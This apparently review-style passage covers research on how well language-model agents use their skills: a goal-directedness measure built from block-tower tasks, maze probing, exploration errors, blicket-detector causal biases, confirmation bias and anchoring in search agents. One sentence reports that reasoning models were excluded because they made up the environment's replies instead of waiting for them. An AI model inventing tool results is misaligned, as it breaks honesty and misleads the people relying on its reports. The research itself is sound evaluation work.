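The height of the finished tower is a poor measure of whether a model used its skills, because a model that measures badly will build a poor tower even when it does its best. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare each model with what its own skills would allow. They define goal-directedness (GD) as:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_full] − E[R_random])

R is the return, which in Information Gathering is the height of the tower, and E is the average over many runs. R_π is the model's return, R_random is the return from random choices, and R_full is the best return that any policy with the model's level of skill could achieve.

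Suppose random choices give towers of 15.0 cm on average, full use of the model's skills would give 18.0 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15.0) / (18.0 − 15.0) = 0.5, so it achieved half of the improvement over random choices that its skills allowed. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its skills, even if its towers were not the best possible. A score above 1 would mean the examiners had underestimated those skills.

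Nobody can observe R_full directly, so Everitt and colleagues simulate it from the separate tests. For Information Gathering, the simulation works like this:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's runs.
2. For each block, pick at random one of the errors the model made when estimating a height was its whole task, and add it to the true height.
3. Choose the two blocks that now seem tallest.
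4. Record their true combined height.

For example, suppose the blocks are 9.4, 8.6, 8.3 and 6.0 cm and the errors are +0.1, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.1 cm. The estimates are then 9.5, 8.3, 8.5 and 5.9 cm, so the simulation stacks the 9.4 and 8.3 cm blocks and records 17.7 cm, when 18.0 cm was possible. The full-use figure is the average of 10,000 such rounds. With larger errors, the simulation more often chooses the wrong block when two are close in size, so a less accurate model is compared with a lower figure.

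The other tasks need a longer chain of simulated steps. For Plan and Execute, the program samples the number of divisions the model managed to list, adds its errors in working out tower heights, and then misplaces as many blocks as the model did when choosing and building. This method only works for tasks that split cleanly into parts from which the result can be calculated. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and assume that a model's goal-directedness is similar on tasks that don't split this way.

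### Fewer measurements inside larger tasks

The experiments, run in March and April 2025, used eight models: three from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 1.5), three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku). All eight took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task. The choice of larger task made little difference.

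In one run of the Combined Task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. It wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each but would proceed for now. It then built a poor pair of towers.

Taking fewer measurements per block is sometimes reasonable. Every extra reading helps when the task is to estimate a single height, but a model that only needs to find the two tallest blocks can ignore one that is obviously short. In a run of Information Gathering with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and then measured the two that seemed tallest three more times each. It built the best possible tower with an average of only 2.5 readings per block. If all the models had been this selective, their towers would have stayed close to the full-use figure, but most fell short of it.

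No model got a full score on Information Gathering or the Combined Task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the difference from a full score could be due to chance. Several models got a full score on Cognitive Effort, where they had nothing to measure.

Performance also dropped less for building towers than for measuring when each was one step of a larger task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out plans as well inside Plan and Execute as they did when building was the whole task. The older OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, carried out plans less well there. They built towers nearly perfectly in isolation but did no better than the other models on the larger task.

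Everitt and colleagues suggest that some models may be less "impatient" with a final step. Feedback is another possible reason. The environment reports the new state after each action, so a misplaced block is easy to notice, but its replies don't reveal a bad estimate. The experiments do not separate these two explanations.

A longer context could also have caused the drop in measuring, since models often do worse as their context grows. To check this, Everitt and colleagues asked the Gemini models for the height of one block at a time in a single conversation, moving on once the model had given a final estimate. They asked for the tower only after the last block. The context was at least as long as in the ordinary task, but the results were generally better. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse with long contexts in some conditions. Context length is therefore not the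 full explanation for the Gemini models, and nobody ran the check on the other five. The results also suggest that a scaffold could help by asking for one estimate at a time.

Encouragement helped less. In Information Gathering, Everitt and colleagues added a line to Gemini 2.0 Flash's prompt that either told it to "really go for it" or said its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The first line led to better towers and the second to worse ones, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model remained far below its full-use figure, which is a little surprising for one of the two highest-scoring models. Those scores are averages over three, four and five blocks, so the shortfall in the hardest version may be larger than they suggest.

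### Why the models stopped measuring

Everitt and colleagues describe the drop as an unwillingness to take enough measurements. Some of their results suggest a stable tendency. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and higher-scoring models were generally more likely to rebuild a tower of 15 blocks after it fell, though the Gemini models did not fit this pattern.

However, the models may simply not have realised how much accuracy mattered. "Really go for it" gives no information about the blocks, but it suggests that a rough answer isn't enough. The instructions for Cognitive Effort were much firmer, with a warning that the problem effectively requires checking every possible division of the blocks. The warning was included because, without a nudge of this kind, the models did not reliably understand that their first idea might not be the best. The instructions for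 measuring only mentioned that several readings were possible. The high scores on Cognitive Effort may therefore be partly due to the warning.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's run is evidence against this explanation, since the model wrote that it should measure more and then didn't. This is a knowing-doing gap, but it is one run of one model. Across the logs, models nearly always understood that they should measure first and then compare arrangements, but that doesn't show they understood how many measurements they needed.

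The third possibility is that developers trained these models to keep their answers short and finish tasks promptly, which conflicts with measuring the same block ten times. Taking ten readings per block requires ten steps for one block and fifty for five, so a model that avoids long runs would take fewer readings per block in the larger task. The step-by-step check is evidence against a fixed limit on the whole conversation, because the Gemini models did better in conversations that were at least as long. It is compatible with a limit on how much work a model does for each request.

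Stating the size of the noise and the required accuracy in the prompt would help distinguish these explanations. A model that had misjudged the need for accuracy should then measure more, while a model trained to be brief might still stop early. Under all three explanations, testing the skill alone would overstate how well the model uses it in a larger task.

### How much is left to explain

A commenter in *GDM paper*, a discussion of these results on the forum site GreaterWrong, calls the measure "mostly saturated", with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%. (GDM is Google DeepMind, where most of the researchers work.) The commenter argues that it can't show whether later models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7 until someone finds tasks on which current models do badly. Everitt and colleagues instead emphasise the shortfall in the same scores. Both readings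 fit the results, because measuring dropped for every model but the drop had only a small effect on the best ones.

The larger limitation is the choice of models, all eight of which date from before mid-2025. Everitt and colleagues also tried models trained to reason at length before answering, but excluded them because these models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The scores are therefore a poor guide to later reasoning models. The experiments also used only one toy environment and no scaffold beyond the basic loop.

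### Wrong moves and wrong maps

An agent that fails may be pursuing its goal with a mistaken picture of the world. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026) tried to detect this by looking inside the model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to move through mazes to a goal square, one step at a time. The prompt showed the whole maze, so the model didn't need to explore, and a program could calculate the best moves.

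The model's accuracy fell as the mazes became harder. About 97% of its moves were optimal on 7-by-7 grids and 79% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts what each square contains from the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text). Together, the predictions form a map of the squares as the model seems to represent them. The probe identified roughly 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions, but was much less reliable about walls.

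On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The equivalent with blocks would be a model that builds the wrong tower because it has the heights wrong.

The 57.9% is hard to interpret as a precise share. A wrong move can match an inaccurate map by luck, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. Across all moves, about 87% were optimal on the real maze and 82.5% on the decoded map, so the real maze predicted the model's behaviour slightly better. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations in a single layer at the positions the probe reads, the model's moves did not change. The probe therefore finds information present in the model, but the model may not use it in that form.

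Another of their experiments resembles adding irrelevant clauses to school arithmetic problems. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from games in its training data that keys are worth collecting.

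### Exploring a map that starts out hidden

Arghal and colleagues had also planned to hide parts of the maze until the agent came near them, but they dropped the plan because the models did so badly. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen, and its reasoning was almost entirely about the next step. They observed this informally and did not count errors.

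Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) did count them in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*. Their agents move around a grid, discovering it one square at a time. Some squares contain tasks with meaningless names such as D7UX, and an agent may have to complete certain tasks before it can complete others. To succeed, it has to find and complete the goal task within a limited number of moves.

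The scoring does not assume any one correct strategy. At each step, a program lists the squares worth heading for:

- If no known task is ready to complete, these are the unvisited squares. A bad move counts as an exploration error.
- If the goal task is ready, only its square counts. A bad move is an exploitation error, meaning a failure to use what the agent already knows.
- If other tasks are ready and unvisited squares remain, the agent may go for either. A bad move counts as both errors.

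A move is bad if it doesn't reach or get closer to any of these squares, or if it adds to a pattern of pointless circling. The program allows an agent to retrace its steps once, because even a good explorer has to back out of dead ends.

Across 13 models, those with fewer exploration errors succeeded far more often (R² = 0.947, on a logarithmic scale of errors), while exploitation errors had almost no relationship with success (R² = 0.006). The link with exploration errors follows partly from the design, because an agent cannot complete a task it has not found. Stronger reasoning models did better, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 100% success rates. This weakens any general claim that models fail to gather information while pursuing a goal.

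Specific help worked well for weaker models. Adding one sentence that told GPT-4.1 to prioritise unvisited squares produced its fewest exploration errors and highest success rate among the prompts tested. That instruction is more concrete than "really go for it" because it specifies the neglected step.

Success also rose when Park and colleagues added to the scaffold a program that listed the visited squares, the reachable unvisited squares and the tasks ready to complete. GPT-4.1 went from 63.0% to 92.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 51.9% to 88.9%. Everything in the list followed from observations the agent already had, so much of the difficulty must have been in keeping track of them. The program also did some of the agent's reasoning, such as working out which tasks were ready.

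Newer models still differ in how efficiently they explore. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), where agents uncover a hidden image by moving across it, a grid map of past moves cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's revisit rate from 16.3% to 6.1%. GPT-5.6 Terra's revisit rate was 46.1% on the second level even with such a map, while Claude 5 Fable searched thoroughly with few revisits.

### Newer models and repeated measurements

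The closest test of repeated measurement in later models is in Karim and Keon's *Explore or Confirm?* (2026). They gave five models a simulated laboratory campaign with a limit of 60 noisy measurements, after which each model had to name the best candidate. Unlike in the block world, each repeat measurement used up a chance to test something new.

On a computer-generated set of candidates, two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38% of their measurements for repeats. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% and usually chose a candidate it had measured only once. GPT-6.1 Sol used 44%, while Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used between 75% and 94%. All five models ended up with worse candidates than the scripted strategies. Later models therefore do not all repeat measurements too little, and several repeat them too much.

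Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning before a single round of measurements, but its final choice still rested on one reading in 78% of campaigns. For the three models that repeated measurements too often, a summary of their own readings changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points, while a list of untried candidates reduced it sharply. Karim and Keon conclude that these models repeated measurements because they had run short of new candidates worth trying.

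## Finding out what makes a machine switch on

An agent can run plenty of tests and learn little from them if it assumes the wrong kind of answer. Psychologists study this problem with the blicket detector, which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000 for research on young children. A child gets some blocks and a machine that lights up when the right blocks are on it. These blocks are called "blickets", a made-up word, and the child can't recognise them by sight. Any single blicket switches the machine on under an "or" rule, while an "and" rule requires all the blickets at once. The other blocks never affect the machine.

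In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave 85 four- and five-year-olds an on-screen version with three blocks. On average, the children lit the machine within 25 seconds but kept experimenting, for a total of about three minutes. They often repeated a combination or changed the order of the blocks, perhaps because they were considering other kinds of rule.

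### Four objects, two of them needed together

Suppose there are four objects, A to D, and the machine needs A and B together. There are 16 possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, so a learner starts with 32 hypotheses. Testing the objects one at a time gives:

1. A alone: off.
2. B alone: off.
3. C alone: off.
4. D alone: off.

A learner who assumes an "or" rule can only conclude that none of the objects matters. A learner who also considers "and" rules has 11 other possibilities left: six pairs, four sets of three, and all four objects. Three more tests are enough to find the right one:

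5. All four together: on, so some combination works.
6. A, B and C: on, so the machine doesn't need D.
7. A and B: on, so it doesn't need C. Since neither A nor B works alone, it needs both.

If the rule had been "or", the four single-object tests would have been enough to find the answer, because A and B would each have switched the machine on. "And" rules look harder here only because the learner started with single objects. A learner who starts with all four on the machine, then removes and replaces them one at a time, will find "or" rules harder. With two blickets and an "or" rule, the light stays on every time, and a learner who assumes an "and" rule would conclude that none of the objects matters. The most informative first test is a pair of objects, which splits the 32 hypotheses roughly in half.

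### A bias towards "or" rules

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns the test into a text game. The machine stands in a room with four or eight objects, two of which are blickets. At each step, the agent puts one object on the machine or takes one off, and the game reports whether the light is on. The agent can take up to 32 steps but may stop earlier. It then gets the full record of its run and has to say whether each object is a blicket. A run counts as a success only if every answer is right.

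The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and QwQ, all from 2024 or early 2025. They generally did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse with "and" rules than with "or" rules. A simple program that always chose the most informative next move got every answer right under both rules and took a similar number of steps for each, so the "and" rule was no harder for a learner with no preference between them. The models' performance gap between the rules persisted when GX-Chen and colleagues used ReAct, asked for a chain of thought, or reworded the instructions to hint at "and" rules.

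To see what went wrong, the researchers measured how much each run had narrowed down the hypotheses. If *N* hypotheses fit the evidence before a test and *M* fit it afterwards, the information gain is log₂(*N*/*M*) bits, so a test that rules out half of them provides one bit. In the game with eight objects, success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with information gain, but a correlation of only 0.33 with the number of different arrangements an agent tried. Choosing good tests therefore seems to have mattered more than trying many arrangements. Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes ruled out hypotheses more slowly than an agent making random moves.

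GX-Chen and colleagues also gave the models complete records of other agents' tests and asked the same questions. This version of the task is static because the prompt contains all the information, so the whole experiment is close to a paired comparison of static and agentic performance. Under the "and" rule, every model did better with the optimal program's record than with one produced by a language model, so some of the agents' errors came from choosing poor tests. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse with "and" rules than with "or" rules, even though the record it received left only one possible answer. GPT-4o's bias therefore appeared in both the static task and the agentic one, where poor tests caused further errors.

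In another static test, the models first read evidence that a machine follows an "and" rule, then results from the same machine with new objects that fit either an "and" or an "or" rule. The light stayed off for object A alone and for B alone, but came on for A and C together. C was never tested alone. If the machine still follows an "and" rule, A is a blicket. If it follows an "or" rule, only C is. In earlier experiments with people, four-year-olds usually applied the "and" rule they had just seen, while adults tended to default to "or". Most of the models answered like the adults.

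GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the preference from text written by adults. The similarity fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since any learner that has mostly met single causes might develop the same preference. The researchers also found that the models explored less under "or" rules, while children did not, and they count this as a bias. This is weaker evidence of bias, because a learner who starts with single objects needs fewer tests when the rule is "or".

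Their remedy is a scaffold that makes the model consider more explanations. It repeatedly prompts the model for possible explanations and discards duplicates. An explanation the model would suggest 50 times therefore counts no more than one it would suggest once, so a strong preference for "or" has less influence. The scaffold then instructs the model to choose actions that would rule out as many of the remaining explanations as possible, and updates the list after each result. With enough different explanations at the start, the agents explored better and no longer did worse with "and" rules. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this only on blicket machines, where a complete explanation is short and easy to check. Listing useful alternatives may be harder for a messier problem.

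### Choosing the tests or watching them

The adults in those earlier experiments had watched someone else's tests, and often inconclusive ones. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked whether adults do better when they can choose the tests themselves. Their 306 participants worked with four objects, two of which were "nexioms", a new word for people who might have heard of blickets. There were three groups of 102, and half of each group had a machine with an "and" rule:

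- Active explorers chose their own tests and stopped when they liked.
- Passive observers each watched the tests and results of one active explorer.
- Passive proposers planned tests of their own but saw the results of an active explorer's tests instead.

With the "and" rule, 69% of the active explorers identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of the observers and 12% of the proposers. The differences were smaller when people had to choose between the two rules: 82% of the explorers, 69% of the observers and 57% of the proposers chose correctly. The adult bias therefore isn't a fixed limit on what people can work out.

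Thinking up tests can't explain the whole benefit, because the proposers did that too and had the worst results. Their 12% is not far above the roughly 6% expected from guessing among all 16 sets of objects. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people need to see the results of the tests they have chosen. Another possibility is that results from someone else's tests confused people who had just planned different ones.

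The models took part only as active explorers. The table shows how often people and models got both the objects and the rule right.

| Explorer | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
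| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Samiei and colleagues write that models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests. Their experiment can't show this, because no model watched another explorer's tests. The closest evidence is the static test by GX-Chen and colleagues, in which older models did better with a record of well-chosen tests than with a record of a language model's tests. The two sets of tests also differed in quality, so the comparison doesn't show whether choosing a test helps a model learn more from it.

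The gap between the rules remains in most of these models, but it has almost disappeared in GPT-5, which did better than the average adult. In its successful "and" runs, GPT-5 used 10.4 tests on average, about as many as successful adults (11.2). Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models stayed below the "top humans", whom they define as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. The model results are less certain than 24 runs would suggest, because each model was tested four times on each of only six arrangements of blickets, at a setting that makes its output nearly repeatable.

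### Tests that fit the guess and tests that break it

A learner who has settled on a wrong rule can still recover by testing something that the rule forbids, but people often fail to do this. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up in twos" and proposes 8, 10, 12 hears "yes" and still can't tell that the guess is wrong. Proposing 1, 2, 3, which breaks the guessed rule, also gets a "yes", which shows that the guess is too narrow.

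Psychologists call the preference for tests that fit one's guess confirmation bias. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, measure it as Wason did:

I:C = (number of tests that break the current guess) / (number of tests that fit it)

I and C stand for incompatible and compatible, and a low ratio indicates a strong bias. The six of Wason's 29 participants who got the rule right with their first announcement averaged 1.79, while the others averaged 0.24.

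A low ratio doesn't always reflect a mistake, however. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that which kind of test is better depends on how the guess is wrong. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the real rule is "increasing even numbers", only a triple that fits the guess can refute it. For example, 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but would get a "no". The ratio works as a measure of bias where the real rule is usually broader than the first guess, which Jhaveri and colleagues say is generally true of their games.

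In their version, a model states its guess and proposes a triple in each of 45 rounds. They tested eight models on 80 games. Three of the models played with their reasoning mode both on and off, which made 11 set-ups. Without special instructions, success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A game counted as a success if any of the 45 guesses was right, so a model could succeed without identifying that guess as the correct one. Within each mode, set-ups with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

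Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts that help people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a feature of the last example, such as rising order, and test a triple with the opposite feature. Dual-Goal names both kinds of triple, "DAX" for those that fit the rule and "MED" for the rest, and asks for a rule for each. They report that these prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the set-ups with reasoning. The table gives separate averages and the results of the same experiment with blickets.

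| Task and set-ups | No special prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number triples, 6 with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Number triples, 5 without | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Blickets, 5 with reasoning | 52% | 62% | not tested |
| Blickets, 4 without | 45% | 44% | not tested |

The prompts therefore mainly helped models that reason before they answer, but reasoning alone did not reduce the bias. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-32B's success with triples from 33% to 41%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Adding Think-in-Opposites raised the ratio to 0.54 and success to 61%.

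The blicket games had four or eight objects, two or three of which were blickets, and used "and", "or" or "exclusive or" rules. Models with higher ratios again succeeded more often, so the bias appeared in both tasks. Qwen3-32B with reasoning gained most from the prompt, rising from 57% to 86%. Both tasks are agentic, though, so these results provide little evidence about whether weaknesses carry over from a static task.

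Jhaveri and colleagues then had Qwen3 models play 1,600 games of triples with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, and trained the same models to produce the tests from those games without the prompt. The trained models did better than before on new triples and on blickets, which were not part of the training. On blickets, they still did worse than untrained models given the prompt. The training also helped the 8-billion-parameter model correct itself in mathematics. When told that an answer was wrong and allowed up to five more attempts, it solved 60% of the AIME problems from 2025, up from 33%. The 32-billion-parameter model gained less, and its gain could be due to chance.

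Most of these models are from 2024 and 2025. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tested some newer ones with words instead of numbers. The player sees three items, such as three vertebrates, and has to find a hidden category that is always broader than the one the items came from, here animals. A player that guesses "vertebrates" and proposes only vertebrates will always be told that they fit. GPT-5.2-Chat found the category in 75% of 100 games, and only 27% of its proposals fitted its current guess. For models without extended reasoning, between 66% and 82% of proposals fitted the guess, and the best of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, found the category in 41% of its games.

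Some of the remaining failures have a different cause. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter or number of vowels. Trying to refute guesses doesn't help much if the right answer is not among them. The "or" bias is a similar problem, which may be why GX-Chen and colleagues had success when they made the model list more hypotheses. However, Bertolazzi and colleagues found only an association between these rules about words and failure, and a model may turn to spelling because it has no better guesses left.

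*Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which has later models play 20 games with hidden rules, reports that Claude Opus 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max test their ideas about the rules and revise them when a result doesn't fit. In one game, the agent chooses dishes for a king and has to learn his tastes from his reactions. Kimi K3 used the reactions to decide which property of the food to test next, while GPT-5 Mini, in one run, kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu.

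### A scaffold for rules that change

Ordinary blicket machines have become too easy for some models. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no scaffold beyond the basic loop, solved every machine they tested under both "and" and "or" rules. Part of the improvement may come from the instructions. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues told the model the two possible rules, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues had told their agents only that there was a hidden rule. A model that knows an "and" rule is possible has less need to think of one. Nobody has run Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the older instructions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the instructions.

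Alderete and colleagues made the task harder by changing the rule during the run. At first, the machine needs two of five objects together. After it has switched on three times, the rule changes without notice. In the hardest version, the machine then needs three objects together, and the agent must work out which three within a total of 75 moves.

The researchers built a scaffold with two parts. The "context graph" is a plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the evidence, and verify the conclusion. The scaffold adds this plan to the prompt at every step, with instructions for each stage, and the agent decides when to move on. The "dynamic behaviours" are monitors that check the run for signs of an unexpected kind of rule. For example, a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judges whether a rule that worked for several trials has stopped working. If Haiku's score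 is high enough, the scaffold notifies the agent that the rule appears to have changed and adds a new stage with instructions for finding the new one.

| Set-up (50 runs each) | Correct, all runs | Correct, runs that continued after the change | Stopped at the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 70% | 73% | 14% |
| With the plan | 68% | 94% | 28% |
| With the plan and monitors | 90% | 95% | 6% |

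The middle column of results counts only runs in which the agent switched the machine on again after the rule had changed. In these runs, the plan accounted for nearly all of the difference. In all eight of its errors, the unaided model answered that the machine needed all five objects. It had noticed that the old rule no longer worked, but had not removed objects to see which ones were unnecessary. The plan's instructions to test combinations and then verify the result address this omission.

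However, the plan did not improve the overall score. It led the agent to experiment more, so more runs reached the point where the rule changed, but in 28% of runs the agent answered immediately after the third success and was wrong. (An agent that stopped earlier was right because the old rule still held.) The monitors reduced these errors to 6% of runs. The unaided model made the same mistake in only 14% of runs, and the difference between 14% and 6% could be due to chance, so much of the monitors' benefit came from fixing a problem that the plan had made worse.

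Stopping right after the change is hardly a reasoning error because, as Alderete and colleagues describe these runs, the agent had not yet seen any sign that the rule was different. A monitor can't detect a change before there is evidence of it, so the monitors may have helped mainly by keeping the agent working longer. Alderete and colleagues adopted the measure in the middle column only after discovering this problem in earlier runs. The plan's advantage on that measure is promising but not firmly established, since it rests on about 30 runs per set-up (p = 0.038).

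They argue that current agents lack the ability to revise their idea of what kinds of rule are possible, and that the scaffold provides it. Their results suggest that the unaided model already had much of this ability. When the new rule was easy, with a single object switching the machine on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found it without the scaffold in 79 of the 81 runs that continued after the rule changed.

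The scaffold mostly supplied strategy. The plan set the order, with single objects first, then combinations, then a check, but the model still had to choose the combinations and draw the conclusion. This helped the model make better use of reasoning it could already do. The monitors supplied more of the reasoning itself, because their designers knew that the rule might change and wrote a question to detect a change. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy depended less on the designers knowing the answer, since the model had to come up with the hypotheses.

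Two other variants show how much the results depended on the designers' preparation. When the right objects switched the machine on only 70% of the time, the agent was correct in 77% of runs alone, 77% with the plan and 73% with the monitors added. The monitor for unreliable machines gave its warning in 77% of these runs, but the scaffold had no method for weighing repeated results, and the warning did not help. When the order of the objects mattered, a monitor for this kind of rule was also available, but the full scaffold succeeded in 30% of runs and the unaided model in 20%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

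## Anchoring and sunk costs in agents that search for information

An agent that gathers its own evidence sees it in a particular order and makes each new choice after earlier work. In people, both the order of evidence and the work already done can distort judgement. Anchoring is the pull of an early figure on a later estimate. In a 1974 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the number on the wheel had no bearing on the question.

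*CogBias* (2026) defines the sunk-cost error as irrationally continuing something because of unrecoverable resources already spent. Suppose a company has spent $90,000 on a program that needs another $20,000 to finish and will then be worth $15,000. Finishing it loses another $5,000, however much the company has already spent. A manager who finishes it to avoid wasting the $90,000 makes the sunk-cost error.

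### Both errors in single questions

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six small, old models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, on the wheel question and similar ones. A higher number on the wheel usually raised the model's average answer, but the size of the increase varied widely between models.

Newer evidence suggests that anchoring depends on what the model knows. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) measured anchoring in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on an index where 0 means the anchor has no effect and 1 means the model gives the anchor as its answer. People score about 0.49. The model scored exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented commodities. Bose points out that the anchor is the only information anyone has about an invented quantity, so repeating it may be rational. By contrast, people can see that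 a number from a wheel of fortune is random.

The static evidence on sunk costs is mixed. In Bose's experiment, mentioning an earlier investment changed gpt-oss-120B's decisions by less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 35 in people. But the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which made the right choice easy. *CogBias* cites a 2024 set of tests in which models recommended continuing failing projects, even when the expected value favoured giving up.

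An earlier message in a conversation can also change how biased a model's next answer is. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, measured nine biases in eight older models on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias). Each model answered with no earlier message, after a neutral user message, and after a user message that displayed a bias. The biased message raised the average score in six models, by 0.022 to 0.051 from starting levels of 0.34 to 0.44. It made no difference to GPT-4o and lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's score.

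In Llama 3.1 8B, a neutral message alone raised the score by 0.086, and replacing it with a biased one lowered the score by 0.035. Without the neutral condition, the net rise would have looked like an effect of the user's bias. Neither kind of message had much effect on anchoring, though the models could still anchor on a number in the question itself.

### Swapping the first two search results

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, looked for anchoring and sunk-cost errors in ten models that search for information. They generated collections of 19 to 29 very short documents about fictional people and events. An agent could search, which returned up to three titles with previews, or open a document to read it in full. Xiao and Yu recorded four stages of each run: the queries, the documents returned, the documents opened, and the answer.

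The anchoring test uses a document as the anchor instead of a number. In one task, the agent must find out who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents in the collection name Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and two name Maren Morrow. The first page of results always contains one document for each name and one irrelevant document. The Morrow document comes first in half of the runs, and the Ashdown document in the other half. The agent has three tool calls, which include both searching and opening documents.

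The effect is how much more often, in percentage points, the agent gives the wrong name when the wrong document comes first than when the right one does. Claude Opus 5, for example, gave the wrong name in 30.5% of runs with the wrong document first and 4.5% with the right one first, an effect of 26.0 points.

The "passive" control removes the search by putting all five relevant documents in the prompt in full, with either a right or a wrong one first and the other four in random order. This changes more than the need to search, because the model also sees all the evidence, reads full texts instead of previews, and has no limit on calls.

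The table shows the effects for eight of the models, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column covers sunk costs and uses a different unit, explained below.

| Model | Anchoring, with search | Anchoring, passive control | Sunk-cost effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 (2.7 to 16.7) | 0.0 (−1.9 to 1.9) | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 (19.8 to 32.5) | 0.0 (−1.9 to 1.9) | 15.0 (10.3 to 20.6) |
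| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 (7.2 to 22.6) | 0.0 (−1.9 to 1.9) | 8.0 (4.4 to 12.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 (37.7 to 52.3) | 0.0 (−1.9 to 1.9) | 5.0 (2.1 to 9.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 (26.2 to 39.7) | −1.0 (−3.6 to 1.0) | 3.6 (0.9 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 (4.1 to 12.1) | 0.0 (−1.9 to 1.9) | 17.4 (12.4 to 23.4) |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 (27.0 to 41.7) | 7.5 (3.3 to 12.3) | 63.5 (55.3 to 70.1) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 (58.1 to 72.4) | 0.5 (−1.4 to 2.8) | 0.0 (−1.9 to 1.9) |

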